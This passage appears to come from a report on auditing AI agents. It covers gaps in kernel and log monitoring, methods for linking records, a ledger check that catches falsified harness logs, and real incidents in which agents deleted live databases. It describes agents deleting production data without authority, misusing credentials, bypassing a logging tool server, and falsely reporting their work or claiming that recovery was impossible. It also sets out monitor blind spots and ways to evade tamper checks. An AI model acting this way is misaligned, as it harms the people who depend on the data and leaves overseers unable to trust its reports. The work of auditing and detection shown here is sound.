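Monitors that read encrypted traffic have to find the right encryption library. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Node.js contain their own copies instead of using the system's library, according to eunomia-bpf, so AgentSight has to locate the encryption functions inside those programs. It can do this automatically when it launches the agent, but to monitor a copy of Claude Code that is already running, the user has to supply the program's location. AgentSight can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, a code editor with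 a built-in agent, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. Coroot had to add separate support for rustls, an encryption library for Rust programs.

An auditor who finds no SQL in the captured traffic should therefore check that the monitor can read messages from the program the agent normally uses to reach the database. One way is to have that program send a harmless query with distinctive text and see whether the text appears in the record. Testing another program on the same machine is not enough, because it may use a different encryption library.

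A monitor may capture only part of a long message even when it finds the right library. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of text per record, so it would cut off the end of a longer message. It marks these records as truncated, so the auditor can at least see that text is missing. Monitors can also lose whole events if the kernel produces them faster than another program can store them.

Some work starts outside the agent's process tree. When an agent starts a Docker container, for example, a background service usually creates the container's processes, so they aren't descendants of the agent. A monitor that follows only descendants would record the request to start the container but miss what happened inside it.

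The kernel record is more direct for local files than for a database, because it can identify both the file and the process that opened it. But a record that a process opened a file doesn't show how much of it the process read, if any. If an agent opens a file of 10,000 customers and reads only the heading, the record of the open looks the same as if it had read every name. ExecWeave's strace records have this limitation. Agent-Warden checks that a read returned some data, but it doesn't track which bytes a program used.

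Programs can also read files without a separate system call for each read. Memory mapping makes a file's contents available as part of the program's memory, and io_uring lets programs submit file operations through a queue they share with the kernel. Agent-Warden doesn't cover either method. This also affects database servers, because PostgreSQL 18 can use io_uring instead of its worker processes. An auditor should check how the server handles file access before treating an absence of read calls as evidence that the server read nothing.

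A hostile program with enough privileges can impair any monitoring on the same machine. Cui and colleagues assume that no agent has reached that level of access.

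## Combining the records and resolving disagreements

No single record contains everything about an action, so an auditor usually has to combine entries from several. Those entries must concern the same action. An auditor who combines entries from different actions may blame one agent for another's work, even if every record is accurate.

### What links one record to another

An auditor joins two records by matching a value that appears in both. This table lists the most useful values for database work, roughly from strongest to weakest.

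| Value | Records it joins | Who supplies it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session credential | Agent session and audit log | The client presents it and the database checks it | Somebody else may have used it |
| Trace ID in an SQL comment | Trace and audit log | The client | The client can omit it or copy another session's |
| Transaction number | Audit log and change stream | The database | Reads usually don't have one |
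| Process ID, network address and port | Kernel record and database log | The operating systems at each end | Pools and proxies hide the original program, and systems reuse the numbers |
| Time | All of them | Each machine's own clock | Clocks disagree, and many things happen at once |

A temporary database account for each agent session is a good starting point, but if the agent reached the database through a chain of other agents, the account may identify only the last one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging the details in the agent's access token and the state of the whole delegation chain at the time of the call.

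When several agents share an account, the tool server can put the trace context in a comment in the SQL:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = $1 WHERE id = $2
/* traceparent='00-4f2a91c07be84d13a6c5027f9e3b18d4-b7d3190c52ae84f6-01' */
```

The database ignores the comment, but the audit log keeps it as part of the statement's text. The client writes the comment, so it can be false. It can also be out of date, because programs often prepare a statement once and run it many times with different values, and every run then has the trace ID from the first.

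PostgreSQL can include the transaction number in each log line, and the change stream contains the same number, so an auditor can follow an UPDATE from the audit log to its commit. The client can't choose this number. PostgreSQL assigns it only when a transaction first changes something, so log entries for reads usually show 0, and an entry that the server writes before the change may also show 0.

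The address and port at each end identify a direct connection while it is open. If a kernel monitor shows that a script connected from port 50140, and the database log shows a query from the same address and port, the query came from that script's connection. If the script connects through a pool or proxy, the database logs only the address of the pool or proxy. Operating systems also reuse ports and process IDs, so the auditor has to check that the connection was open at the time of the query.

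*CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an eBPF monitor to put a span's ID into the header of the network packets that carry a request, and a second monitor reads it on the receiving machine. An ordinary program can't easily change this ID, whereas it can easily change a comment in its own SQL. However, the method needs a monitor at both ends, which rules out most managed databases.

Even a reliable identifier shared by two records doesn't prove that one event caused the other. ExecWeave (Wong and Chen) treats two records with the same request ID as an exact match of identity, but not as evidence of causation.

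### How clocks and busy systems cause wrong matches

If two records share no identifier, the auditor may have only their timestamps, which come from clocks that never agree exactly. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a message that takes 50 microseconds to arrive. The sender's clock reads 1,000 when the message leaves. The receiver's clock is 250 microseconds slow, so it reads 800 when the message arrives. The message seems to have arrived before it was sent, and the auditor can't tell from the timestamps which clock is wrong.

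The researchers tested this on five machines that set their clocks with NTP, the usual internet time service. The timestamps put the events in the wrong order in 44.978% of 100,000 probes. Many other results in the paper are illustrative, but they measured this one on real machines.

The risk depends on how far apart the events are. If L is the true gap between two events, σ is the standard deviation of each clock's error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of the wrong order is:

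```
P(wrong order) = 1 − Φ( L / (σ√2) )
```

If two clocks' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds, events 0.038 milliseconds apart appear in the wrong order 47.9% of the time, and events 1.82 milliseconds apart 0.5% of the time. Database work is usually slower than that. Clocks this accurate will almost never reverse a request and its reply if they are 12 milliseconds apart, but clocks with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds would reverse them about 20% of the time.

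Impossible sequences can be useful because they reveal that a clock is wrong. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted the timestamps at one stage of an AI service and counted cases where data seemed to arrive before it was sent. A shift of a few milliseconds produced such cases, even though the model took hundreds of milliseconds to respond. But a clock error can also put events in a wrong order that looks plausible.

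Accurate clocks don't help much to match records if many requests overlap. Suppose a tool server receives tool calls from 20 agents and sends 20 SQL statements within a few milliseconds. Without trace IDs, an auditor would have to guess which call led to which statement.

CrossTrace makes such guesses from the usual delay between an incoming request and the outgoing requests it causes. The average delay is the difference between the average start times of the two groups, so the program can calculate it before matching any requests. It then discards candidates with delays over four times the average, learns the typical pattern of delays from the easy cases, and picks the most likely match for each of the others.

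Phan and colleagues tested this on a hotel-booking application. They recorded 10,000 separate requests, so they knew the correct matches, and then shifted the times to make the requests overlap. With 250 to 500 requests at once, CrossTrace was right 98% of the time. With more than 1,000, it was right just over 90% of the time for one service and 88% for another. Simply choosing the closest request did much worse as the load rose. In about 60% of CrossTrace's errors, the correct match had scored lower than the one it chose, for instance because that request had taken unusually long.

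These results are good enough for finding a slow service, but in an audit, 98% accuracy would mean that about 200 out of 10,000 statements were matched to the wrong tool call. Most companies run far fewer than 250 agents through one tool server, so their accuracy might be higher, but an auditor couldn't tell from the matches alone which ones were wrong.

### Linking only when one candidate fits

ExecWeave guesses less often. It tries to link a command in an agent's trace, such as `python3 fix_invoices.py`, to a process in the operating system's records. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than an admitted gap, because it can blame one agent for what another did. Their program works as follows:

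1. It reads the command from the trace and gives up if the command is too complicated for its parser.
2. It searches for processes that started after the command, within three seconds by default. The search ends sooner if the tool call finishes or the trace contains another command.
3. It keeps every process whose program name or arguments fit.
4. If exactly one process remains, it links the command to that process. If there are none or several, it makes no link.

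ExecWeave labels each link as inferred and non-causal and gives it a score between 0.80 and 0.95 for the kind of evidence behind it. The score isn't a probability, and ExecWeave never uses it to choose between two candidates.

ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each finding:

| Grade | Basis |
|---|---|
| A | A system-call record ties the effect to a process, and the record marks the link as causal |
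| B | A periodic snapshot does the same |
| C | The record ties the effect only to the session, or marks the link as non-causal |
| D | The program inferred the link |
| U | The evidence is missing or doesn't fit any other grade |

A finding gets the grade of the weakest evidence it depends on. Suppose system-call records show that a process deleted a file, which is grade A evidence, but ExecWeave inferred which command started the process. The finding that the agent's command deleted the file would get a D. The grades describe how the collector obtained the evidence, not whether the collector's records are truthful or how serious the action was.

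Wong and Chen tested the rule with artificial records designed to cause mistakes. When several processes fitted a command, ExecWeave made no link, as intended. A version that always chose the nearest process made false links in the same tests. When the researchers removed the correct process from the records, ExecWeave linked the command to a wrong process because it was the only one left that fitted.

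This could easily happen with real agents. For example, two agents might run the same script within a second of each other, and the monitor might miss one of the processes because it ended between snapshots. ExecWeave could then link both commands to the one recorded process, since it doesn't check whether it has already linked that process to another command. The rule protects against ambiguity only when the auditor can see it, and missing records can hide it.

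The tests also showed no advantage from ExecWeave's more elaborate matching, since a simpler rule that compared only the program's path gave the same results on all of the artificial records.

It is better still to avoid guessing whether two records concern the same file. Bao and colleagues point out that similar text can only suggest a match, so AgentLoupe attaches an identifier to the file itself.

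### Checking the harness against an outside ledger

Comparing two records of the same events can reveal changes to one of them. For *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues kept an outside ledger of the events in a harness's log. Careful readers in their earlier tests had missed about half of the changes to the log, but the ledger let a simple program find nearly all of them.

The ledger stores two sets of records in a database table that accepts new rows but not edits. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A second monitor records the files that change, the processes that start, and the exit code each process returns when it ends (normally 0 for success).

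To check a log, a program divides it into units, such as a reply from the model, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It searches the log for each unit in the ledger and reports any that the harness left out. It also runs a reverse check, which searches the ledger for each unit in the log and reports any that the harness invented or changed. The text has to match exactly, except for spacing and special characters.

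The researchers developed the rules on runs with Claude Sonnet 5, then tested them on runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. They finalized every rule before the first GPT-5.5 run.

| Result | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entries found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Changed entries found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entries found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
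| Unaltered logs flagged by the reverse check | 1 of 115, with exemptions added later | 0 of 84 |

The low false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs depends on exemptions. A harness writes some text that never reaches the model, so the reverse check needs a list of cases to ignore. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness saves but doesn't send back to the model. The researchers had exempted this output for one harness and later extended the exemption to two more. An auditor with only the original exemptions would have had to investigate 36 more false alarms than the reported rate implies.

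The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules to fit them. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The comparison in the other direction reported omissions in 15 of them, and these were real, because SWE-agent had again failed to save tool calls that it refused. To check that the rules weren't too loose to catch anything, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered logs from both sets with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged all 199.

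Two of the five harnesses were missing from this test, so the researchers ran them later under the same rules. The reverse check flagged none of their 56 unaltered logs, and the two comparisons together found 52 of 56 alterations. In one of the four misses, the altered log showed a failed test as passed. The reverse check had detected the change, but an exemption for shortened outputs suppressed the alarm. Each exemption that prevents false alarms also gives a dishonest harness a way to alter the log undetected.

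The researchers then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence to a place where it didn't belong, and all of these passed. In database work, copying a genuine reply of "1 row updated" could make one update look like two. A stricter rule that limits how often the log can reuse a sentence caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness that had previously passed.

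### When both accounts contain the same lie

Comparing a log with a copy of the model's messages can't expose a false result if the harness sent the same false result to the model. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model or the log received it. The proxy then copied the false result into the ledger.

The exit codes revealed the false report because the operating system had recorded that the test process failed. In 11 of 14 runs, there was a failing test for the harness to disguise. A check of the exit codes flagged all 11 of those runs and none of 14 honest runs.

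In two of the 14 runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude correctly reported both as unfixed when it read only the harness's log, but reported both as fixed when it also received the ledger. Two runs are too few to show a pattern, but a reviewer could make the same mistake by counting the two copies of the test result as separate evidence, even though both came from the harness.

The ledger also needed protection. At first, its two writers shared one database account, and the harness inherited the account's connection details, so the harness could have added rows that appeared to come from the process monitor. None of the five harnesses did, but for the GPT-5.5 runs the researchers gave each writer its own account and made the database reject rows written in the other's name.

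Some changes remain hard to detect. If a harness alters the final tool output, the proxy has no copy to compare it with, and the process monitor has only an exit code. The ledger doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes. An operator could also rewrite the whole ledger, and then only the model provider's copies would help. In the additional runs with the last two harnesses, the provider returned copies of just 72% and 74% of the calls. Neither the ledger nor a receipt from the harness can show whether a database later rolled back an update.

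### A worked case

The following case is invented. A customer-support agent reports that it changed the email address of one customer, number 2207, and read nothing else. The company had created a temporary database account, `agent_s381`, for the session. The agent was supposed to use a tool server on the same machine, which adds a trace ID to its SQL. The trace contains these spans:

```
Span                           Start          Duration   Status
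invoke_agent support_agent     09:14:02.100   7,900 ms   OK
├─ execute_tool get_customer   09:14:03.901      19 ms   OK
│  └─ SELECT customers         09:14:03.908       6 ms   OK
├─ execute_tool update_email   09:14:05.311      22 ms   OK
│  └─ UPDATE customers         09:14:05.318       9 ms   OK
└─ execute_tool shell          09:14:07.020   1,640 ms   OK
```

This mostly fits the report. The agent looked up a customer and changed an email address, and both operations succeeded. It also ran a shell command, but the trace doesn't include the command's text.

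The audit log has three entries for the account. They appear here in shortened form, with the statements' values filled in:

```
Time          Port   Transaction  Statement                                 Rows    Trace
09:14:03.512  50112            0  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 2207        1  8c1f
09:14:04.925  50112       118402  UPDATE customers SET email ... id = 2207       1  8c1f
09:14:06.941  50140            0  SELECT * FROM customers                   48,210  none
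```

The change stream for the same period contains two transactions:

```
BEGIN 118401
table public.orders: INSERT: id[integer]:90417 status[text]:'new'
COMMIT 118401
BEGIN 118403
table public.customers: UPDATE: id[integer]:1186 phone[text]:'555-0142'
COMMIT 118403
```

Finally, a kernel monitor on the agent's machine recorded the following:

```
09:14:03.880  pid 6110  tool-server  connect   database, from port 50112
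09:14:07.041  pid 6184  python3      execve    check.py, started by the agent's shell
09:14:07.160  pid 6184  python3      openat    tool-server.conf
09:14:07.188  pid 6184  python3      connect   database, from port 50140
09:14:07.352  pid 6184  python3      recvfrom  9.6 MB received in total
```

**The email address.** The trace ID links the UPDATE span to the audit log, which shows that the database executed the statement and that it affected one row. The transaction number, 118402, should link the audit log to the change stream, but it doesn't appear there. It could also be missing because the transaction was still open or changed only an unlogged table. But customers is an ordinary table, the stream continues long after the connection closed, and the customer's record still contains the old address, so the database must have rolled the update back.

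The trace, the audit log and the change stream only seem to disagree. The tool server received a success message for the UPDATE and the database did execute it, but the transaction then rolled back. The records don't show why. The agent may have reported the tool server's response in good faith.

The audit log shows that a query from the agent's account read all 48,210 customer records. The query has no trace ID, so it didn't come through the tool server in the usual way. The account name alone doesn't prove that the agent ran the query, because another program could have used the password.

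The database's clock was between 396 and 402 milliseconds behind the agent's machine. The trace shows that the customer lookup ran between 03.908 and 03.914 seconds past the minute, while the database logged it at 03.512. The email update gives a consistent result. Without a correction, the timestamps would seem to rule out the agent's script as the source of the large query, because the database logged the query at 09:14:06.941 and the script didn't start until 09:14:07.041. After the correction, the query finished at about 09:14:07.340, when the script was connected.

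The port number identifies which process sent the query without relying on clocks. The query came from port 50140, which belonged to the script at the time. The agent's shell had started the script, and the script had opened the tool server's configuration file, presumably to get the password.

The script received 9.6 MB, but it may have passed only a summary to the model. The model provider's copy of the conversation could show whether any customer's details reached the model. Either way, the agent's claim to have read nothing else is false, because it used a script that read the whole table.

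The report also implies that the agent changed no other customer's data. The audit log contains no other write from the agent's account. The change stream contains only two committed transactions, and both match audit entries from other accounts, so neither is evidence of a change by the agent.

| Claim | Decisive evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It changed customer 2207's email address | The transaction never committed, and the old address is still stored | False |
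| It read nothing else | A script it started received 48,210 customer records | False |
| It changed no other customer | No record of another write by the agent | Supported, if the logs were complete |

The last verdict is weaker than the others because it relies on a missing entry.

### What a missing entry is worth

How much a missing entry counts depends on the miss rate, which is the chance that a record would contain no entry for an action that really happened. Let m be the miss rate and p the probability that the auditor gave the action before looking. If the record never contains false entries, the probability that the action happened despite the missing entry is:

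```
P(action | no entry) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)
```

Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't make an update, and the audit log misses 5% of updates. In 200 such cases, the agent would have made the update in 100, and the log would miss 5 of those updates. It would also have no entry for the 100 cases without an update. So the agent would have made the update in 5 of the 105 cases with no entry, or about 4.8%.

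With a miss rate of 99%, the formula gives the 49.7% calculated earlier for a system that keeps 1% of traces. This table adds other starting probabilities:

| Miss rate | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 28.6% | 78.3% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 49.7% | 89.9% |

The middle row uses the rate at which ExecWeave's 20-millisecond snapshots missed the shortest processes in Wong and Chen's test.

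The starting probability of a hidden write matters too. In the worked case, the auditor has just found that a script bypassed the tool server and read the whole table. The auditor might reasonably consider a hidden write more likely after that, and would then need a more complete record to rule it out.

A record's miss rate depends on the kind of action and the route the agent took. In the worked case, the trace recorded both of the tool server's statements but could not show the script's query, because the script had no tracing. An auditor should therefore estimate the rate for the particular kind of action and the route the agent could have taken. One way is to carry out test actions of that kind by that route and count how many appear in the record. If all of 100 independent test writes appear in the log, the miss rate for writes like these is probably below about 3%.

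### When two records can fail together

A second record helps most if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the audit log misses 5% of updates and the change stream misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same update only 0.5% of the time:

```
0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005
```

But they may share a weakness. If both send their entries to the same storage service, for example, an outage could erase the same hour from each. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a failure, and the rates of 5% and 10% apply the rest of the time. The chance that both miss the update is then:

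```
0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0249
```

This is about 2.5%, five times the earlier figure. (If the 5% and 10% already include the shared failures, it is about 2.2%.) If the starting probability that the agent made the update is 50%, the probability that it did so despite both missing entries rises from about 0.5% to 2.4%.

Adding a third record that uses the same storage would barely help. Even if it missed only 10% of updates outside storage outages, the chance that all three records miss an update would still be just over 2%. Moving one of the existing records to separate storage would help more, because an outage would no longer erase both.

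Records can also share a weakness because of who controls them or which machines they cover. One administrator may be able to switch off the audit log and delete the change stream's replication slot. A kernel monitor and a trace may both cover only the agent's usual machine, so neither would show a query the agent sent from another machine.

The arithmetic is also valid only if entries go missing by accident. If an agent can bypass a tool server's log by connecting directly to the database, the log's miss rate for that route is 100%, however low it was in tests.

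## What the records settled in real incidents

The invented customer-support case had a full set of records. In two real incidents where agents deleted live databases, the public evidence was mainly the agent's own explanation, the companies' statements and the recovered data. The recovered data was especially useful because the agent or the customer had at first believed it was gone.

### Replit: a false claim that recovery was impossible

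In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had assured him its rollback feature didn't cover databases and that all versions of his were gone. He added that the rollback had worked after all. His posts about the deletion and the recovery both date from 18 July, so he seems to have discovered the error quickly. According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that the database had been restored from a backup and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination".

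Trying the rollback was the best test of the claim because only a successful restore could show that a backup was usable. A list of backups would have shown only that copies existed. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of taking its word.

A rollback can also destroy evidence. According to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack, rolling back reverses both database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI, so anyone investigating what an agent did should export the conversation before restoring the data. A rollback also affects the whole development environment, according to the same description. SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, reports that the agent had direct access to live data during development, which may be why this rollback recovered that data.

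The restored data doesn't show which commands the agent ran or why. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A log of statements and row counts would make part of this explanation easy to check, by showing whether the queries returned nothing and whether they ran before the deletion. If both were true, someone would still have to find out why a database full of records had appeared empty.

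Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data. He promised a review to "determine exactly what happened", NDTV reports. Replit ran both the agent and the platform, so it was best placed to find out, but a customer who doubted its findings would have had few records of his own to check them against.

### PocketOS: the founder's account

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of the company's database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

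According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

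Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still didn't know whether it could recover the data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, so he believed PocketOS's recent backups were gone. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy.

Meanwhile, rental companies were facing customers whose bookings they couldn't find. Crane spent a day helping them reconstruct the bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. These records were useful because they were independent of Railway, so a deletion there couldn't affect them. They could also reveal missing data, since some newer customers were in Stripe but not in the restored database.

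His post isn't entirely consistent. He quotes a reply that Railway's chief executive gave him after he raised the alarm publicly, but later complains that the chief executive had not responded in public.

### PocketOS: the provider's account

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He confirms that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, received an authenticated request to delete the volume and carried it out. The two accounts differ more on access and backups.

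| Subject | Founder | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token had unrestricted access | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Undoing the deletion | The API had no safeguard | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | They were on the deleted volume | Separate disaster backups existed at another site |
| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

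Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice of access level obvious. He also explains that a side effect of the deletion request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. A customer who checked the dashboard would therefore have wrongly concluded, as Crane did, that the backups were lost, even without relying on the agent.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the restoration itself took about an hour. Most of the delay came from finding out that a usable copy existed and getting the right people to restore it.

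Neither account is neutral. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab also uses his post to promote Railway's own tools for agents. But both reported that the restoration succeeded, and because they had reason to disagree, believing this doesn't depend much on trusting either of them. It is less certain that every record came back, which PocketOS could check by comparing the restored bookings with the payments, calendars and emails it had already collected.

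### What the agent's confession explains

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote a detailed confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed instead of checking. News coverage gave the confession a lot of attention. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the explanation "revealing".

Most of the confession's factual claims have a better source.

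| Claim in the confession | Better evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume | Railway's record of the request | Confirmed by Railway |
| Nobody had asked it to | The conversation before the deletion | Crane's account agrees |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | The session's tool calls | They would show whether it had opened the pages |
| Deleting a volume is irreversible | An attempt to recover the data | Railway recovered it |
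| It thought only the test environment would be affected | No outside record | Unconfirmed |

Only the last claim would explain the deletion, and it is the hardest to check. The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that assumed it had done something wrong. The claim may be correct, or the model may have composed a plausible explanation from the conversation, much as agents in experiments repeated false claims of completion when researchers asked them again.

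Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable way to fix an unrelated problem. This matches the confession but probably isn't independent confirmation, because Railway's API could record the request and the token, but not the agent's reasons.

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. Railway's record could therefore identify the token but not show that an agent had used it. Attributing the deletion to the agent requires the session log, which should contain the command and Railway's reply.

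### Who holds the evidence

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first on what the investigator can reach. They distinguish three levels of access:

- **White box:** the model's internal parameters and training data, normally available only to its developer.
- **Grey box:** logs, prompts, tool calls and settings, which a company that uses somebody else's model may have.
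- **Black box:** only the system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, which may be all that a regulator has.

They illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can follow the tool calls, the model's developer can look for a fault in its training, and a regulator can only test the assistant from outside unless the firm or the developer cooperates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that AI companies have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence. A developer may also update the model without announcing it, so a regulator who repeats a request weeks later could be testing a different system.

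For a database incident, the provider's logs usually matter more than the model's internal parameters. PocketOS had the agent's session, while Railway had the API records and the disaster backups, so neither could establish the whole course of events alone.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a report, but the reports may not rest on three independent sets of evidence. Hugging Face produced the server logs and OpenAI produced the agent logs, so a match between them would be strong corroboration. An outside evaluator who works only from logs that one company supplies can check that company's reading of them, but can't tell whether the company left any out.

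Time also limits what investigators can collect. Both deletions came to light quickly because people needed the missing data, but unauthorised access that leaves the data in place can stay hidden for much longer. OpenAI did not learn about access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 until August, at least 44 days later, and it reported the matter to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A log kept for 30 days would have expired before OpenAI knew to ask for it. Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 likewise covered breaches dating back to April, so the oldest evidence was at least two months old by then.

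### What one agent leaves on disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what an investigator could recover from a computer that had run OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files and send messages for its user.

They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and copied the whole disk before and after each action. Comparing consecutive copies showed which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out unrelated background activity and checked the recovered contents against what they had typed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to find where it stores data.

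The session transcripts were the richest source. They contain the ID, name and arguments of each tool call, with a matching entry for the result, the time and whether an error occurred. For a database query, an investigator could expect to find the SQL and the reply that reached the agent. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index, but leaves the contents on disk.

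A separate runtime log also records when tool calls start and end, using the same IDs as the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert therefore suggest looking for calls that appear in the log but not in the transcript, which could mean someone edited the transcript. But OpenClaw writes both records, so the comparison can't reveal a call that it left out of both.

There may also be little time to make this comparison. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts or its logging settings change, so an investigator who restarts it two days after an incident could erase the log. Copying the disk first avoids this.

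When OpenClaw hands part of a task to a sub-agent, it creates a new transcript that labels the main agent's instruction "user", so someone who read only that transcript could conclude that a person had ordered the action. The record of the handover in the parent session would show that the instruction came from the main agent. OpenClaw also keeps a list of sub-agents, but by default it may remove an entry an hour after creating it.

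The researchers could not fully reconstruct the text the model received before it acted. OpenClaw assembles that text from instructions, memories and earlier messages, but doesn't keep a permanent copy. An investigator can recover some earlier file contents from the agent's read and edit commands, but the transcript won't contain changes the user made directly to those files.

The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete. OpenClaw stores the reasoning that the model's provider returns, which for Claude and Gemini is only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they cite other research showing that models often leave out considerations that shaped their answers. A summary written before the deletion would still have been better evidence of the PocketOS agent's reasons than a confession written afterwards.

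Repeating a task doesn't establish what the agent originally did. When researchers asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks regularly. An investigator who found no scheduled job could wrongly conclude that the agent had never set the reminder. If an agent deletes a test database when someone reruns its instructions, the rerun shows that it can make that choice but doesn't prove that it did so the first time.

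The study covers one program on one operating system, and only files on disk. Gruber and Hilgert did not measure how often an investigator would reconstruct an incident correctly or how long the files survive in everyday use. Other programs may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen, which had recovered no structured records of tool calls.

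### Whether a conclusion follows from the log

An investigator with a good set of files can still reach the right conclusion without evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice when this happens as they read agents' logs.

The logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as paying bills at a simulated bank. The researchers chose 64 cases and picked one value from each, such as the account number that received a payment. They asked whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited as its source.

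In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it. It cited its source as "in-3". The obvious guess is that in-3 means the bill, but only a table that links the agent's labels to the saved records can establish this. If C is the set of earlier records that contain the value, and R is the set of records that the cited labels refer to, the correct answer is the overlap between them:

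```
answer = C ∩ R
```

Without the table, R is unknown. A careful reader would report that the bill contains the account number but the evidence doesn't show which record the agent cited.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read all 64 cases under four conditions in each of two studies, for a total of 1,024 readings. The second study tested the effect of the table. In 28 of its cases, nobody could answer the citation question without the table. In the other 36, either the agent had cited nothing or no earlier record contained the value.

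| Reader and evidence | Correctly declined to answer | Correct answer with support | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways. Without the table, 22 of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers were correct, as were 12 of Luna's 21. An investigator who put these correct answers in a report would still be presenting guesses as findings.

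An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of the problem. With the table, Sonnet's answers matched the complete record in 49 of the 64 cases, up only slightly from 46 without it. Its evidence justified its answers, including correct refusals to answer, in 49 cases, up from 26.

Checking with a second model doesn't solve this. Without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so someone who treated their agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11.

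In the same test without the table, Sonnet identified every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so the errors weren't due to trouble finding it. Yun and colleagues also replaced labels such as "in-3" with meaningless strings, in case the familiar labels encouraged guessing. Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

In the first study, adding the agent's own explanation to the tool log didn't help either model find the value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, but these differences are too uncertain to show that the explanations did harm.

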